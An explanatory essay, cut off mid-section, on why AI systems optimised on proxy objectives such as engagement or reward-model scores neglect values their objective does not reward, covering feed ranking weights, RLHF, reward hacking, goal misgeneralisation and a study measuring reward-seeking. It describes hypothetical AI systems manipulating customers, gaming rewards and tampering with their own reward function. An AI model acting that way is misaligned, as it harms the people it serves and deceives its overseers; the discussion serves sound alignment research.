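# Why systems optimised on proxy objectives may fail to act on values their objective does not reward

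## What an objective rewards and what a system only predicts

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that scores a system's actions or outputs. A chess program's objective may be the result of the game. A social media feed's objective may be the clicks, comments and viewing time its posts are likely to get. Designers build or train the system to score well on this quantity. Often the quantity is a proxy objective, which stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure or write down. The system can have accurate information about what its proxy leaves out. A feed may predict that people will regret an evening of viewing and still select the videos that lead to one, because it selects videos by their score on the objective, and the objective does not count regret.

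*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The objective has different names in different fields: a route planner minimises a cost, a statistician minimises a loss, a learning system collects a reward, and an economist's agent maximises utility. Each is a number that need not match the intended value, which is what the people concerned want the system to serve. A system represents a value if it has information it can use to predict how people would judge an outcome. It acts on the value if its choices depend on how outcomes score on that value.

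### Scoring in training and scoring in use

An objective can influence a system before it goes into use or while it is running. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system tries actions and receives a reward for each. An algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes this process for the models behind ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. After training, the policy produces answers without anyone computing a reward.

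A feed works differently. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how one usually selects items. A fast filter cuts a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a ranking formula scores each candidate, and the user sees the top scorers. The formula is typically a weighted combination of predicted user responses and other signals. It runs at every visit, so a change to its weights takes effect the next time a user opens the feed.

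The predictions in that ranking formula come from models with their own objective, a loss that measures how far each prediction was from the actual outcome. A model can therefore predict satisfaction perfectly while the ranking formula gives its predictions no weight.

People also use "objective" for company goals, which causes some confusion. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of objective in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The levels are company-wide targets such as revenue or daily users, team goals over six to twelve months, the measures that decide whether a new feature launches, and the terms of the ranking formula itself. The statement that a platform maximises engagement (recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time)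 could refer to any of these levels. Only the formula directly determines which post a user sees next, and the other levels affect that choice by changing the formula.

How much an objective shapes the outcome also depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly options are selected for a high score. Choosing the better of two posts applies little pressure, while choosing the top ten of several thousand applies much more, as does a long training run that keeps shifting a policy towards whatever scored best.

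### Two posts and one weight

Suppose a feed has one place at the top and two posts that could fill it. Its forecasts are perfect. On a scale from 0 to 1, post A scores 0.60 on engagement and 0.30 on satisfaction, meaning how the reader would rate the post if asked. Post B scores 0.40 and 0.80. The feed ranks by

score = engagement + *w* × satisfaction

where *w* is a weight that the designers choose.

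| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Top place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |

At *w* = 0, the feed shows A, although it correctly predicts that B would satisfy the reader far more. Even a perfect forecast would not change the choice, because the formula multiplies the forecast by zero.

A small weight on satisfaction may also change nothing. B leads by 0.50 on satisfaction and trails by 0.20 on engagement, so it wins only if 0.50*w* is greater than 0.20, that is, if *w* is above 0.4. For any such pair, the threshold is the engagement gap divided by the satisfaction gap. At *w* = 0.2, B could not win even if A satisfied its reader not at all (0) and B satisfied its reader completely (1), because both posts would score 0.60. The designers could truthfully say that their formula includes satisfaction,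 even though it would not change which of these two posts wins.

A post with engagement of 0.55 and satisfaction of 0.80, however, needs a weight of only 0.1 to pass A, so it ranks first at *w* = 0.2. A small weight therefore acts rather like a tie-breaker among posts with similar engagement, and its effect on a whole feed depends on how many such posts there are.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model, trained on survey answers, that estimates the probability that a user is satisfied with a video in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. The final ranking formula uses this estimate as one input among others and gives videos with high predicted interest "a modest boost". In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So giving predicted satisfaction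 a modest weight can improve satisfaction without reducing engagement. The figures do not separate the benefit of better predictions from the benefit of weighting them, but the predictions could have had no effect if the ranking system had not used them.

### Why designers use proxies

A designer who wants satisfied readers could set *w* high, or rank by satisfaction alone. The most obvious obstacle is that satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks. Platforms record clicks in ordinary use, but they have to ask people about satisfaction. Surveys reach a very small fraction of users, as Stray and colleagues note, and paid raters are expensive. Platforms therefore survey a few people and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop at which one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. This means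 that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation, whereas the two-post example assumed perfect forecasts.

Poor predictions of a signal can justify giving it a low weight. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) analyses a model much like the example of the two posts, in which one user faces two items and the better one should come first. If the items' producers don't try to game the ranking, the best weight on a signal is proportional to how well it separates the better item from the worse, divided by the variance of the system's prediction of that signal. If likes separate the two items twice as well as clicks do, but the prediction of likes has four times the variance, likes should get half the weight of clicks. A low weight on satisfaction therefore doesn't prove that the designers care little about it. Staff usually set these weights by hand, using experiments,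 surveys and their own judgement.

Delay is another obstacle, because tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks and some effects take far longer to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. The company would have chosen the wrong formula, even by its own standard, if it had relied on a short test. Researchers at Meta try to avoid the delay by asking people, straight after a video, how likely they are to come back for more like it. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, found that the answers predict next-day return better than clicks or other survey questions do. But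 this method uses a chain of proxies, in which a model predicts the survey answer, the answer predicts a return the next day, and the return stands in for lasting worth.

Users, creators, advertisers and people who never open the app also want different things from a feed, and they disagree about how to define a value such as safety from hate speech. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on welfare economics to argue that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so it will always fit some people's values badly. A company can put off settling these disagreements by counting clicks, but the count still favours some people's interests.

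If a company wants engagement for its own sake, then engagement is a fair measure of what the company wants, and a proxy only from the user's side. But the two interests may conflict less than this suggests. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies a mathematical model of a feed in which the policy that maximises engagement serves users badly, while another policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and benefit to users. The result is about a model, not a real platform, but it suggests that some neglect of users comes from the difficulty of measuring what they want and gains the company almost nothing.

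Designers also fail to foresee some of the ways a system can earn reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare rewards to contracts, which never cover every contingency, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

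### Reward models

Trainers of language models face the cost problem too. Having people score every response would be expensive, and people give inconsistent numbers, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The common solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three parts: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise a policy against the reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model itself, learns to give each response a single number such that the gap between the numbers predicts the choice. In the standard version,

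probability that people prefer response 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as compressing the many qualities people judge in a response, such as truth, tone and safety, into one number. That number implicitly weights those qualities, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

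The same arithmetic applies to a system that writes posts instead of ranking them. Suppose its reward is engagement plus 0.2 times satisfaction. Drafts like A receive a reward of 0.66 and drafts like B receive 0.56, so training makes drafts like A more likely, even if the model could correctly predict which draft readers would be happier to have read. OpenAI writes that the reward signals in its own training and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour.

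### Rewarded, unrewarded and penalised values

An objective rewards a value if more of the value, with everything else held fixed, raises the score. It is indifferent to the value if the score stays the same, and it penalises the value if the score falls. In the two-post formula, these cases correspond to *w* above zero, at zero and below zero. An omitted value is one that the objective does not depend on at all. Designers rarely mean to penalise something people want, but they can by accident. For example, a formula that subtracted points whenever someone closed the app would penalise a post that answered its reader's question so completely that they left.

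A system that is indifferent to something can still damage it when avoiding the damage would slow down the rewarded task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and has no penalty for breaking a vase. Nothing in this reward favours breaking the vase, so it survives if it stands in a corner. But if it stands in the robot's path, the robot knocks it over, because going round it takes time and brings no reward.

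The same happens in a feed, where places are limited. At *w* = 0, A scores 0.60, B scores 0.40, and A takes the top place. If the formula instead penalises satisfaction, with *w* = −0.2, A scores 0.54, B scores 0.24, and A still takes the top place. The reader cannot tell the two formulas apart. Both deliver satisfaction of 0.30, when B would have delivered 0.80. Choosing between the posts at random would have delivered 0.55 on average, so the formula that ignores satisfaction does worse on it than chance.

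Effort is limited, like places in a feed, and economists have long argued that rewarding one task can draw effort away from others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow their example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The pay scheme doesn't penalise teaching creative problem-solving, but test preparation takes up the teacher's limited hours. A flat salary may then be better, even though it removes the incentive for the part of the job that is easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that AI systems with a fixed budget of effort put less of it into qualities outside the evaluation than the designer's own weights would.

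Besides scarcity, the loss requires that the rewarded quantity and the neglected value rank the available options differently. If B's engagement were 0.65 instead of 0.40, B would rank first at *w* = 0, so a formula that gives satisfaction no weight would still happen to put the more satisfying post first. If the two posts had equal engagement, that formula would leave their order to chance, while one that penalises satisfaction would always put B last. If the page had room for both posts and the reader read both, the order would hardly matter.

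## Why representing human values does not make a system act on them

A feed could forecast satisfaction accurately and still rank posts without using the forecast. It is harder to accept that a machine that seems to understand people in general could also fail to act on what it understands. In the Munk Debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed a machine that is asked to fix climate change and eliminates humanity as the source of the emissions. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. A machine smarter than people in every respect, she said, would surely understand why they had made the request.

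*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* traces the phrase to Richard Loosemore, who used it in 2012 or earlier. Loosemore thought it inconsistent to suppose that a machine could handle the countless subtleties of outwitting everyone who tries to switch it off, yet fail on something as plain as people shouting that they do not want to be made happy this way.

But the machine in these stories could predict the shouting perfectly and still have an objective that gives it no weight. Mitchell and Loosemore are right that such a machine would have human values in some sense, and the disagreement is largely about which sense.

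### Three ways to have a value

A system may hold predictive information about a value, as the feed does when it forecasts satisfaction. It may also answer people's questions about how good an outcome would be, with answers close to human judgement. Holding the information does not guarantee such answers. A model trained to predict clicks may contain patterns that would reveal which readers are lonely, yet nobody may know how to extract them, and a system that can talk may lie or stay silent. Even a system that answers accurately acts on the value only if it uses the value as a standard for selecting its actions.

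A con artist who reads people well can predict what will flatter a widow, what will worry her and how she would feel if she learned the truth. He could explain to a cellmate exactly why he wronged her, though he would give her a different explanation. Her feelings influence his choices, but only through their effect on how much money he gets. He reassures her because she signs more cheques when she feels safe, and he would frighten her if that brought in more.

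A language model that answers ethical questions correctly is a harder case. It has the relevant information, and people can get it by asking. If its task is to give the answer people would approve of, then predicting that answer and giving it are nearly the same act, so it makes little sense to say that the model knows the value but does not act on it. Suppose the same model sells phone contracts by chat and is rewarded for each sale. Its ability to explain why misleading a customer is wrong does not determine which message it will send, and models sometimes break rules they can state.

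| Case | Predicts the value | Answers questions about it | Chooses by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed with zero weight on satisfaction | Yes | Yes, if staff read the forecasts | No |
| Con artist | Yes | When honesty costs him nothing | Only as a means to money |
| Model asked ethical questions | Yes | Yes | In its answers; elsewhere, unknown |

Information is still necessary. A system that cannot tell honest messages from misleading ones can favour the honest ones only by luck, or because someone gave it a rule that happens to have that effect. The argument below is only that information is not sufficient.

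### The argument in four steps

1. The system takes the actions that score best on its objective.
2. A value V makes a difference to that choice only where V helps to predict the score.
3. So the system's representation of V affects its actions only as a means to the score.
4. So wherever serving V does not raise the score, the system neglects V or exploits what it knows about V.

The step from the first two claims to the third is easier to see in symbols. Suppose the system picks the action *a* with the highest expected score, and that V can turn out in several ways, each written *v*. Then

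expected score of *a* = Σ P(*v* | *a*) × E[score | *a*, *v*]

where the sum runs over every *v*. P(*v* | *a*) is the system's knowledge about the value: how likely each result is if it takes the action. E[score | *a*, *v*] is the score it can expect given that result. If this expected score is the same for every *v*, the probabilities simply add up to one and drop out. Better knowledge of V then cannot change the choice.

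For the model that sells phone contracts, V is whether customers are glad of what they bought. Out of every 100 customers, a plain pitch sells contracts to 30, of whom 27 are pleased and 3 are disappointed. A pushy pitch sells contracts to 40, of whom 20 are pleased and 20 are disappointed. The model can predict these outcomes, and its objective counts the contracts that customers keep.

If nobody can cancel, the pushy pitch keeps 40 contracts and the plain pitch keeps 30. If every disappointed customer cancels, the pushy pitch keeps 20 and the plain pitch keeps 27. In general, if a share *c* of disappointed customers cancel, the pushy pitch keeps 40 − 20*c* contracts and the plain pitch keeps 30 − 3*c*, so the plain pitch scores higher when *c* is above about 0.59. The model represents the same information about disappointment in every case, but its choice changes because disappointment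 lowers the score only when it leads to cancellations.

The same example shows how a system can exploit a value. Suppose that 20 of the 100 customers never cancel, even when disappointed, that the other 80 always cancel when disappointed, and that both groups respond to the pitches in the same way. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it does best by using the plain pitch on everyone, which keeps 27.6 contracts on average. Once it can tell them apart, it keeps 29.6 by using the pushy pitch on the 20 who never cancel and the plain one on the rest. This better understanding of the customers raises the average number stuck with a contract they regret from 0.6 to 4.

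The argument does not imply that a machine can never act on human values, since designers can make the score depend on V.

The claim that the system takes the highest-scoring actions is the most open to doubt. It is true of a ranking formula by construction, but a trained policy may never compute its reward, and there is evidence that training does not always produce a policy that pursues what it was rewarded for. The claim also assumes that the system searches its options thoroughly. When many options score about equally well, something other than the score has to decide between them, and in a language model that could be a habit learned from human writing.

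### The genie and the programmer

Rob Bensinger gave the argument its best-known form in 2013, with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and gets a disaster. The machine is intelligent enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to be cruel. The remaining explanation is that the wisher's values are part of its model of the world but not of its goals.

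Bensinger also argues that programmers must write the first version of the machine, which he calls the seed, before there is any superintelligence to consult. If they wanted to tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is, they would have to write that instruction in code, using whatever signs of friendliness they could define at the time. If those signs were slightly wrong, the mature machine would understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

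Readers disagree about what the phrase means. It can suggest a machine that understands an order and disobeys it, but the researcher Matthew Barnett reads Bensinger as warning of a machine that follows its given objective exactly and is indifferent only to the intention behind it. Bensinger has largely accepted this reading. He has also said that he wrote the piece soon after first encountering the subject, and that it too readily assumes someone could write a machine's goals by hand.

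One critic objects that an argument about handwritten goals does not carry over to language models, and that it shows only that the genie *might* not care. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. The four-step argument applies to learned objectives as well as handwritten ones, but it is also conditional, since it describes what happens if the score determines the actions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between understanding what people want and being motivated to do it. He supposes that programmers have given a machine the final goal of making people happy, and that it decides to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom writes that the machine "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but it would use that understanding only as a means to its final goal.

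Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom explains that such a goal is hard to write at all because programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition would have to come down to mathematical operations and addresses in memory. This view was reasonable in 2014, but language models have since learned a workable concept of happiness from text, and they learn it before their trainers decide what to reward. A more recent critic of Bostrom says this turns a problem that nobody could solve even in principle into one that is merely tricky. The critic still expects bad results from naively training a system to score well on the learned concept.

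### Does a value that people can query bring action closer?

Barnett made a related argument in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He said that researchers at MIRI had described two tasks as hard. The first was to specify human values by producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. The second was to get a machine to pursue whatever the function rates highly. He argued that GPT-4 seemed close to accomplishing the first, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get back an explicit judgement nearly as good as an average person's.

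He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the second task is easy. He also did not say that MIRI had expected advanced machines to misunderstand people, though several critics responded as if he had.

Part of the dispute was about what an earlier example meant. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the danger with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods. Barnett took this as a story about an instruction that omits most of what the speaker wants, and noted that GPT-4 usually does what people intend. Bensinger replied that the broom was never supposed to have misunderstood the word "fill". He thought that even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes that a powerful system could maximise without serious side effects.

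Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said that human values are complicated and that the difficulty is getting all of that complexity into the machine's preferences. In his view, better predictions do not help with this.

Defenders of MIRI's view argue that preferences are much harder to instil than beliefs because bad preferences are less likely to cause failures that lead to their correction. A machine with false beliefs about people makes wrong predictions, and the flaw in its reasoning will probably cause failures in other subjects too. A machine that cares too little about human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics. Critics answer that in machine learning the trainers choose what to correct, so if half of the training examples penalise cruelty, training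 will correct cruelty just as it corrects false beliefs.

I think the critics are right about behaviour that trainers score, but in that case the objective already includes the value. Their answer helps less with a value that nobody scores.

Soares doubted that GPT-4's answers to moral questions capture what matters. A model may correctly answer that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He said the hard part is singling out a concept that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, which ordinary moral questions do not test. He expected a bad future from any machine that optimised very hard for GPT-4's notion of "moral". He also attributed at least 80% of the overall problem to the difficulty of aiming a machine at any chosen target, even one as simple as making diamonds.

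Bensinger asked what anyone gains by having a machine query a language model, since it could already query a person. One answer is that a person consulted by phone is slow, lacks the context and cannot judge millions of decisions, while a language model can rate every one of them. Evaluations of roughly human quality at this scale let designers include values that they would otherwise leave out.

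Lauro Langosco pressed Barnett for one example of how the full problem had become easier now that GPT-4 can report human values. A possible example appears in Barnett's replies to other critics, where he described using the model's judgments as the reward for training another system. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction for machines of about human ability. But he said it would also need a way to make the trained system actually adopt the goal, and a way to supervise machines whose work people cannot check.

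Barnett and Soares both accept that predicting a value differs from preferring it. They disagree about how much it helps to be able to query a model for evaluations based on human values. Barnett thinks these evaluations supply a good reward model, which is a large part of what designers lacked. Soares thinks they would fail under strong optimisation, and that most of the problem lies elsewhere anyway. Barnett's proposal is also consistent with the four-step argument, because it gets a system to act on human values by making the score depend on them, which someone still has to do. The new objective is still a proxy, because it measures what a model reports about people's values.

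*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that understanding a request does not make a machine want to fulfil it, but argues that trainers can point a machine's motivation at concepts it has already learned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this to some extent. A limited set of human judgements generalises well because the model already has the relevant concepts. Designers could also build an agent around a language model and state its goals in plain English. Steve Byrnes proposes a more direct method, in which trainers would get a system to represent a concept such as human flourishing, find the active units in its network, and connect them to the part of the system that assigns value to plans.

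These methods partly answer Bensinger, who assumed that programmers must fix a machine's goals before it understands anything. That assumption makes sense if the machine's abilities might grow suddenly and unpredictably. Neural networks have so far learned gradually enough for trainers to pause while they can still correct a model that already understands people fairly well. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* concedes that the resulting alignment would be loose and might not last through further learning or in unfamiliar situations.

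### Whether enough understanding brings motivation

A much older tradition holds that knowledge can change what a rational being wants. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* presents the question as a dispute between followers of the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that beliefs should fit the world but desires are beyond rational criticism, so learning more can show an agent how to get what it wants without giving it a reason to want something else. Kantians hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so greater knowledge should change desires, and the desires of rational beings should eventually converge.

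A reader's comment on the article disputes this account of both philosophers. Hume allowed that facts change desires. For example, someone who wants a glass of gin no longer wants to drink it after learning that the glass contains petrol. Kant's moral law, the reader says, is a formal principle that any agent must presuppose, and does not direct the agent towards a particular end. The four-step argument allows for cases like the gin example. New information can change nearly everything a system does, as it changed the sales model's choice of pitch, but the standard that makes the information relevant stays fixed, whether that is a liking for gin or a count of contracts.

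The Kantian claim cannot be true of every system that holds information about values, because the feed that makes perfect forecasts but gives no weight to satisfaction is a counterexample. *What might superintelligences value?* accepts something close to this, since it limits convergence to rational agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine without these could still be extremely effective at getting results.

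The con artist needs only accurate predictions of the widow's behaviour to rob her. A Kantian might object that he does not fully understand her, because full understanding goes beyond prediction and includes seeing her interests as a reason to stop. To defeat the argument, the Kantian would have to show that machines need this richer understanding to be capable, and that it would override the objective that selected their actions. One sign of this would be that machines with different objectives made more similar choices as their knowledge of people improved, even when those choices lowered their scores.

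Even this would not guarantee a good outcome for people. *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that a superintelligence seeking to understand the universe might discover some cosmic purpose and abandon its earlier goals for it. Humans could be irrelevant to that purpose, so a machine built to be friendly might set them aside. For the argument to fail as its critics hope, rational beings would also have to converge on values that include the ones people want served.

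### Concepts learned before the reward

Writers at MIRI often compare AI training with evolution. Sex evolved for reproduction, but people who learn this do not give up contraception. Understanding what evolution selected for does not motivate them to pursue it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies an important difference between evolution and the training of language models. Evolution could not have made humans directly motivated by genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models learn what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean from human text early on, before the training that shapes their final behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know these concepts without being moved by them, but he argues that learning them so early makes them more likely to structure its motivation.

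A model could learn a value that nobody rewards if training strengthens a concept it already has. Suppose raters reward a model for clear and courteous answers and never test whether it admits its mistakes. Training might teach it clarity and courtesy as separate habits, or it might strengthen the model's existing concept of a helpful person, which fits the rewards just as well. Helpful people usually admit their mistakes, so the model would then pick up that value too.

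Carlsmith notes that fairly basic training easily produces good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. Researchers who look inside models also often find concepts that people recognise, though he warns that they are more likely to notice and report familiar concepts. He complains that people worried about AI treat each case of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look alien if people fully understood them.

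Early learning gives a model concepts of human values, but it also gives it other concepts that fit the rewards. A model trained on text about honesty has also been trained on text about flattery, salesmanship and passing exams. "What the raters will approve of" fits the rewards at least as well as "what a helpful person would do", and it fits better wherever the raters make mistakes. A more detailed representation of the world makes both concepts easier to pick out, so the outcome depends on which one training favours.

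Carlsmith's point therefore weakens the argument without defeating it. If a trained system could act on a value that its objective leaves out, the claim that the score selects the actions would be only roughly true. But to defeat the argument for language models, the good concepts would have to guide the system's actions reliably, even when a policy aimed at approval would score higher. Carlsmith asks only for machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks they could do so with somewhat alien motives, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without labelling every picture as people would.

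## Whether training reward determines what a system pursues

The argument that a system neglects unrewarded values assumes that the system takes the actions that score best on its objective. A feed picks posts this way, but reward affects a language model during training, by changing the network that later writes its answers. Whether the trained model still behaves as if it were trying to score well depends on how training changed the network.

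### What a reward changes

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change the weights in a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A grader, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, gives each answer a reward.
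3. The algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, often the average for that prompt.
4. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of each answer, and then shifts the weights so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The reward only sets the size and direction of each change to the network's weights. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input, and no step in the training cycle makes reward the network's goal.

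Policy gradients change a system's weights in whatever way makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. They do not generally reinforce the reasoning behind a good answer. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a much-discussed essay, originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but Turner later corrected this.

A simplified model shows what the cycle does to a value that nobody scores. Let *p* be the share of answers of some type, *r* the average reward for that type, and *r̄* the average reward over all answers. Each update changes the share by

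change in *p* = *η* × *p* × (*r* − *r̄*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. Now take a trait that some answers have and others lack, such as candour. Adding up the changes for every type of answer that has the trait gives

change in the trait's frequency = *η* × covariance of trait and reward

so the trait spreads if answers that have it earn more than average, and declines if they earn less. George Price published an equation of this kind in 1970 for the frequency of genes under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, to track traits that become more or less common although the reward does not target them.

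Suppose the model that sells phone contracts mentions a contract's main drawback in 60% of chats before its sales training, and that its reward is one point per sale. In each round of training, the share of each kind of chat, with or without the drawback, grows or shrinks in proportion to its sales.

| Sales when it mentions the drawback | Sales when it does not | Chats that mention it after ten rounds |
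|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 25% | 35% | 5% |
| 35% | 25% | 98% |

When the reward depends only on sales, candour survives if it doesn't affect sales, gives way to a less candid pitch if it reduces them, and spreads if it increases them.

In real training, every answer depends on the same weights, so an update that improves the opening of a sales pitch may also change how the model handles complaints. If the reward does not depend on candour, it does not correct an accidental loss of candour, which can therefore erode even when it does not conflict with anything the reward favours. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model slows this erosion.

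The share *p* also appears on the right-hand side of the update, so a behaviour the model never tries cannot earn the reward that would make it common. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) therefore predicts a model's motives from how far each motive leads to behaviour that training selects and how likely the motive was to begin with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which early differences between dispositions grow during training. So a value the model picked up from human text can have a large advantage over a rival that would earn slightly more reward but rarely appears.

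### Turner's case against reward as a goal

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such systems. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later, the robot becomes able to predict that the button changes its network. It could seize the button, but its training has never strengthened plans to do that. If it now steers towards tidy rooms, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

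Turner disputes the argument that training, because it selects for high reward, should eventually select systems that aim for reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching the only red object in a room, its behaviour in training is consistent with seeking reward, that particular object or red things. He also cites evolution, which selected animals for genetic fitness without making fitness their goal.

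Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume the system explores its options very thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably end up crossing the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real systems do not explore that thoroughly, so he thinks the proofs have little bearing on them.

These arguments do not apply to every algorithm. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, supports Gwern's view. It searches for moves that its network predicts will lead to a win, so its objective guides each move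 as well as its training.

Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. A training algorithm can search for policies that earn high reward even if the resulting policy pursues something else. *Two notions of a goal* separates success metrics from target states. For a darts player, the score is a success metric and the part of the board he aims at is a target state. He can improve by learning from his scores without thinking about them as he throws.

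Turner admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. He also noted that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, because such reasoning would help with all of them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly because language models already have a concept of reward that training can strengthen. But he still does not expect ordinary training to produce a model that reliably tampers with its reward instead of doing its task. When Anthropic tried in 2024 to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

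Turner's essay weakens the argument about unrewarded values much less than its title suggests. The sales model in the table stops mentioning drawbacks because candid chats received less reward, and this can happen even if the model has no concept of reward. Whether reward becomes a goal matters more in situations unlike training, where a system that seeks reward may act differently from one with habits that were rewarded in training.

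### Goals that only coincided with reward

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an early demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues something that only coincided with reward during training. They trained an agent to play a simple platform game, where it earned reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles on the way.

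Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, but the two can need different remedies. OpenAI's boat-racing system needed a better reward. In the coin game, the reward was correct, but the designers needed training levels where running right did not lead to the coin. A system can therefore neglect a value that its objective rewards if training never separates that value from something easier to learn.

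Soares thinks that discussions of goal misgeneralisation often mix up two problems. He imagines people training an AI to make others happy. During training, it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people's troubles. In one version, the AI does care about something like happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate, heavily defended cells and pumps them full of opiates. In the other version, it never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other desires, such as for energy and memory, that together happened to produce kind behaviour in training. With more power, it can satisfy those desires in other ways, and it spends most of its resources on things that make nobody happy.

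To prevent the opiates, designers would have to make the AI's concept of happiness match theirs even in cases that never arose in training. Preventing the other outcome would require making the AI pursue one concept instead of a mixture of desires that happens to balance. Soares thinks "misgeneralisation" is an especially bad name for this second problem, because the AI was never pursuing a concept of happiness that it could extend too far.

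### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model's normal behaviour reveals little about which of these things it pursues. If a grader rewards honest answers, a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will both answer honestly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a way to tell the two models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

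They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer a longer form called a for-loop. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

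grader gap = comprehension rate when graders reward comprehensions − comprehension rate when graders reward for-loops

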